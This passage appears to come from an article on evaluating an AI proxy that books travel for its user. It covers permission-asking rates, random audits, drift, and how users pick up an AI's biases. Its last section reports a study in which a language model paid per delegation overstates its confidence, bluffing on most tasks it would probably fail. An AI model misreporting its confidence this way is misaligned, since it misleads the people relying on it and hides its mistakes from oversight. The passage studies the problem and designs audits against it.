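The phrasing of the question also affected how often the models chose to act. Pochampally gave them 48 of the scenarios in five equivalent formats. The share of cases in which the model acted varied by at most 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, but by up to 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. A threshold chosen under the test's wording may therefore let through far more or far fewer actions under the product's wording.

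In the last main experiment, the models had to carry out the same 48 tasks with simulated tools. They no longer saw a proposed action, but they could always ask the user a question. Every model asked for permission less often than it had when judging. The table shows four of the models. The last two columns cover the 29 scenarios in which Pochampally could compare the details of the action exactly.

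| Model | Asked, when judging | Asked, when using tools | Chose to act, when judging | Acted, when using tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% | 45.5% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% | 61.4% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% | 64.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% | 72.4% | 64.8% |

The two Gemini models asked less and acted much more. But five of the ten models, including Sonnet and Sol, acted slightly less often with tools than their judgements implied, so they must have ended more tasks some other way, such as by explaining or refusing. The experiment changed several things at once, including the response format and whether the prompt mentioned permission, so it can't establish why the models asked less.

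The benchmark uses students' judgments as its reference, which limits what a principal can learn from it. The students agreed only moderately about whether to act (0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and one model's agreement score varied by 25 points depending on which student was the reference. More importantly, the students weren't the users in the scenarios, who are invented, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model acts against its own principal's wishes. The results on wording and tools are more reliable because they compare each model with itself and don't depend on the students.

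The traveller's evaluator can test how her proxy behaves with tools by running the held-out cases through the complete system, connected to a dummy booking site, and seeing which ticket it buys. Someone should check the results by eye. When Pochampally required every detail of an action to match exactly, only 59% of the models' calls to the intended tool passed, though two human reviewers judged that 94% and 96% of those calls did what was intended. Most of the rejected calls differed only in form, as when two systems write the same date differently.

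The rehearsal should include the questions the proxy asks, because some need more than one reply. Pochampally answered 227 of the models' questions with a fixed "yes". The models then went ahead after 97.5% of the simple requests for permission but only a third of the questions about timing, which a yes doesn't answer. If half of a proxy's questions need a second message, asking is a greater burden than was assumed when the threshold was set.

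A principal can also leave the proxy less to interpret by giving it written rules. When a written rule settled the matter, the three models that Pochampally tested decided correctly at least 97% of the time. An instruction such as "always ask before buying a ticket I can't cancel" is likely to work better than leaving the proxy to infer that preference.

### Mistakes that leave no record

A rehearsal uses old cases, so the evaluator also has to measure how the proxy does on new ones. Suppose the proxy handles 1,000 travel decisions in a year. It asks its principal about 300 and acts alone on the other 700. Before each question, it records its best guess at her answer, and 180 of the 300 guesses turn out to be right.

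The log therefore gives a match rate of 60%, but only for the cases the proxy found hard. She never made a choice in the other 700. The proxy's true match rate could be anywhere from 18%, if it was wrong in all of those, to 88%, if it was right in all of them. A lack of complaints doesn't narrow the range much, because she may never learn that a better ticket was on sale.

The same gap makes it hard to test a replacement proxy. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a lender that wanted to test an AI on old loan applications. The lender could check whether borrowers had repaid loans that the AI would have refused, but it had no repayment records for loans that the AI would have granted and a loan officer had refused. Likewise, an evaluator who replays the traveller's year through a new proxy can score it on the 300 questions she answered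 but not on the 700 bookings she never considered.

The remedy is to have her choose in some of those 700 cases anyway. Each time the proxy acts, the case has, say, a one in ten chance of being audited. In an audit, she sees the options as they were when the proxy acted, in shuffled order, before any confirmation reaches her. She has to choose for herself, because her approval of a finished booking would be weak evidence. The selection has to be random, because auditing only the bookings that look odd would miss mistakes that look normal.

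Suppose she audits 70 of the 700 and disagrees with the proxy in 7. The proxy was then wrong in an estimated 10% of the cases in which it acted, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 19%. That is roughly 70 unwanted bookings in the year, though the number could be anywhere from 35 to 135. If the proxy's average confidence in those cases was 97%, it was overconfident, because the interval for its accuracy is 81% to 95%.

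To estimate the match rate over the whole year, the evaluator has to combine the audits with the questions, weighting each answer by one divided by the probability that the evaluator would see it. The proxy's questions always produce an answer, so each counts once. Each audited case had a one-in-ten chance of being audited, so it counts ten times. Pooling the answers without these weights gives 243 right out of 370, or 66%, which is far too low because hard cases are heavily over-represented.

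| | Cases | Answers seen | Right | Weight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy asked | 300 | 300 | 180 | 1 | 180 |
| Proxy acted | 700 | 70 | 63 | 10 | 630 |
| Total | 1,000 | 370 | 243 | | 810 |

The match rate is therefore about 81%, with a margin of error of about 5 points, which comes entirely from the audited part. The same weights can be used to calculate the Brier score and the calibration gap.

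Some of the seven misses may come from the traveller's own inconsistency. If she repeats her own choice 90% of the time, even a perfect proxy would fail between 5% and 10% of her audits. Giving her a few of the audited cases again a week later shows how much of the error rate comes from this inconsistency.

A developer can also use audits to adjust the threshold while the proxy is running. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, propose a system that consults a person whenever its confidence is below a threshold and spot-checks a random share of the rest. The aim is to keep the share of errors that nobody reviews at a target α. Every time a review finds an error, the threshold changes by

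η × (1 − π − α) / π

where π is the probability that the system would review that case, and η sets the size of the steps. Suppose α is 20%, η is 0.01 and spot checks cover a tenth of the confident cases. An error found by a spot check raises the threshold by 7 percentage points, because it probably stands for ten such errors. An error in a case the system would have asked about anyway has π = 1 and lowers the threshold by 0.2 points.

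The method needs no assumption that the confidence is calibrated or that conditions stay the same. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors escaping review differs from the target by at most

(1/η + 1/spot-check rate) / expected number of errors

This guarantee is almost useless to the traveller. Her proxy made about 190 errors in the year (120 wrong guesses in the cases it asked about and about 70 in the others), so the bound is 110/190, or 58 percentage points. For a developer whose proxies make 20,000 errors, the bound is about half a point. The proof also assumes that the reviewer is always right, but someone choosing between two similar tickets can choose wrongly.

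### Changes that make the result stale

A year of audits describes that year. Four kinds of change can make the result misleading, and each has its own signal.

| Change | Signal |
|---|---|
| The principal's preferences | She answers old test cases differently, by more than she does when retested after a few days |
| The mix of decisions | The share of each kind of decision moves, while accuracy within each kind stays the same |
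| The model | The proxy answers a fixed set of cases differently, by more than when the same version runs twice |
| The principal's adoption of the proxy's habits | A frozen copy of the original proxy matches her more often than it used to |

People's preferences can change quickly around events in their lives. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Each described something new they planned to do, used a seven-point scale to rate six preferences it might affect, and rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 such events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. Some of that may be ordinary inconsistency, but three points is a large move.

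Li and colleagues then tested 25 models on simulated users with six months of conversations. In some cases, a life event had changed what the user wanted, and the user had mentioned the event but not the new preference. Each question had five possible answers, and one of the four wrong ones fitted the old preference. All 25 models chose that answer in more than a quarter of their mistakes, the share expected if mistakes were spread evenly. The best model answered 52.8% of questions correctly over the whole test.

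The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had all got wrong without the history. It is also debatable whether a model should have guessed some of the changes. In one example, a user who enjoyed Socratic discussion wants direct advice after becoming a chief executive, a change in preference that doesn't follow from the promotion. But when one added sentence stated the change, the accuracy of two of the newest models rose by 11 to 22 points. So after the traveller starts a new job or has a baby, the proxy should ask her what has changed. If its mistakes in the audits keep matching what she used to choose, it is probably relying on outdated preferences.

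The mix of decisions is easier to monitor, because the evaluator can count them without asking her. In the earlier example, the proxy did worse on expensive bookings, but only one in ten was expensive, so its match rate was 87%. If she changes jobs and half of her bookings are expensive, the rate falls to 75%, even though the proxy and her tastes are the same. The evaluator can reweight the old results as soon as the mix changes, provided the test included enough expensive bookings.

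The model can change without notice. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that providers update models without changing their names. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The evaluator should therefore rerun a fixed set of cases regularly and after every announced update.

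*RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests on which two consecutive versions of the proxy choose different kinds of outcome, such as acting and asking. This measure misses a new version that still acts but buys a different ticket, so the evaluator should also count changes in the ticket. It also doesn't show whether the new version is better or worse. The evaluator can check that by comparing both versions' choices with the traveller's recorded choices, as long as those are recent. The evaluator should rerun the whole set of requests for each new version, because there may be no quicker way to find the cases that got worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single warning sign works for every update.

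Some answers will differ even if the model hasn't changed. Kaplan's remedy is to run a *null test* first, comparing the model with itself. In a 2023 comparison that Kaplan cites, the same version of GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 2.8% of repeated questions, and GPT-4 to 7.0%. If the proxy changes its pick in 10 of 200 cases when the old version runs twice, and in 28 of 200 when the new version replaces it, the update has almost certainly changed its behaviour. Even if no picks differ in 200 cases, up to about 1.5% of the proxy's decisions could still have changed.

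Changing a model's settings can matter as much as replacing the model. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering test questions, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A developer who shortens a proxy's reasoning to save money should therefore treat the changed proxy as a new version and test it again.

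The last change, in which the principal adopts the proxy's choices as her own, is the hardest to detect because it makes the proxy look more accurate. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had people classify images of tissue with help from a biased AI. The participants kept making the AI's errors after the help stopped. A traveller whose proxy has booked layovers for a year may likewise start choosing them herself. Her own answer isn't enough to establish whether this has happened, since participants in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* underestimated how much a biased AI had influenced them.

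A rising match rate can therefore be misleading. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) had 201 people play a game in which an "AI" predicted whether they would take one box or two. The first box always held $1. The second held $3 if the "AI" had predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The prediction for each person stayed the same in all five rounds, yet accuracy across the group rose from 50.7% to 59.2%.

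The rise came mainly from people who were always predicted to take two boxes. They kept finding the second box empty, so they learned to take the sure dollar as well. Naito and Shirado call the rise a self-fulfilling prophecy, but this explanation is plainer. The study is weak evidence that people adopt an AI's tastes, but it does show that a predictor can become more accurate without learning anything.

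An evaluator can check whether the principal has moved towards the proxy by keeping a copy of the proxy from the first day, with its original records, and comparing its old answers with her new choices on the same cases. If they match more often than her original choices did, she has moved towards it. If her changes are concentrated where the proxy used to be wrong, and she hasn't changed in areas where it never acts, its influence is the likely cause.

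Whether this drift is a problem depends on the choice. In the tissue experiment it was, because the AI's answers were wrong. If the traveller has come to like layovers, the proxy's bookings now suit her, but its higher match rate is no longer evidence that it understood her originally. A warning may help prevent the drift. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that people picked up less of an AI's bias when told how often it was wrong than when told how often it was right. "Wrong on one booking in ten" is therefore a better label for the proxy than "90% accurate".

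### Rewarding a proxy for being trusted

All these checks assume that the proxy reports the confidence its evidence supports. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that has a reason to misreport its confidence, because it earns a fee every time a user delegates a task to it, even if it fails. The agent knows its chance of success and reports high or low confidence. The user then delegates the task or does it herself, and she sees how well the agent performs only if she delegates.

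Honest reporting is provably not an equilibrium in a two-round version of this game. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck when a failure followed a high report. The agent could then earn a fee by bluffing, with no penalty, so it would bluff.

A language model playing the agent did much the same. The researchers told it the true odds for each task, so it didn't need to estimate them. It reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail.

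In a second experiment, the model had to judge its own chances on real mathematics questions. It was overconfident by about 10 percentage points when the researchers simply asked for its confidence, and by 19 points in the game. Its confidence was also less informative in the game, where it averaged only 14 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with 29 points outside the game. Of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, 87% were right outside the game and 74% were right in it.

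The experiments show how a model may distort its confidence if its developer gives it an incentive like the fees in the game, but not that assistants do so when nobody mentions payment. Recalibration can't restore the resolution lost to this distortion. Arghal and colleagues estimate that 71% of the user's loss comes from information the reports no longer contain, which the user can't recover even if they know the agent is bluffing.

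A booking proxy would risk even less by bluffing. In the game, a bluff leads the user to delegate, and the user then sees the failure. A booking proxy that overstates its confidence acts without asking, so the traveller may never see its mistake. Random audits restore some of the risk of being caught.

A developer therefore shouldn't reward a proxy for how often its principal trusts it, whether through a commission on each booking or by training it to ask fewer questions. Adding a penalty for miscalibration doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the proxy earns $1 whenever it acts, may act only if it states at least 95% confidence, and pays $10 times its Brier score, estimated from the weighted audits and questions. If its true confidence is 60%, stating 95% adds 0.35², or about 0.12, to its expected score and costs it about $1.23, more than the $1 it earns by acting. If its true confidence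 is 90%, stating 95% costs it only about 3 cents. The proxy gains by overstating its confidence whenever its true confidence is between about 63% and 95%.

The developer can instead penalize the proxy by the number of minutes the principal loses, which is one for each question and 20 for each wrong booking, and count each mistake found in an audit ten times. The proxy then gets the lowest expected penalty by acting without asking only when it is more than 95% likely to be right, which is also best for the principal.
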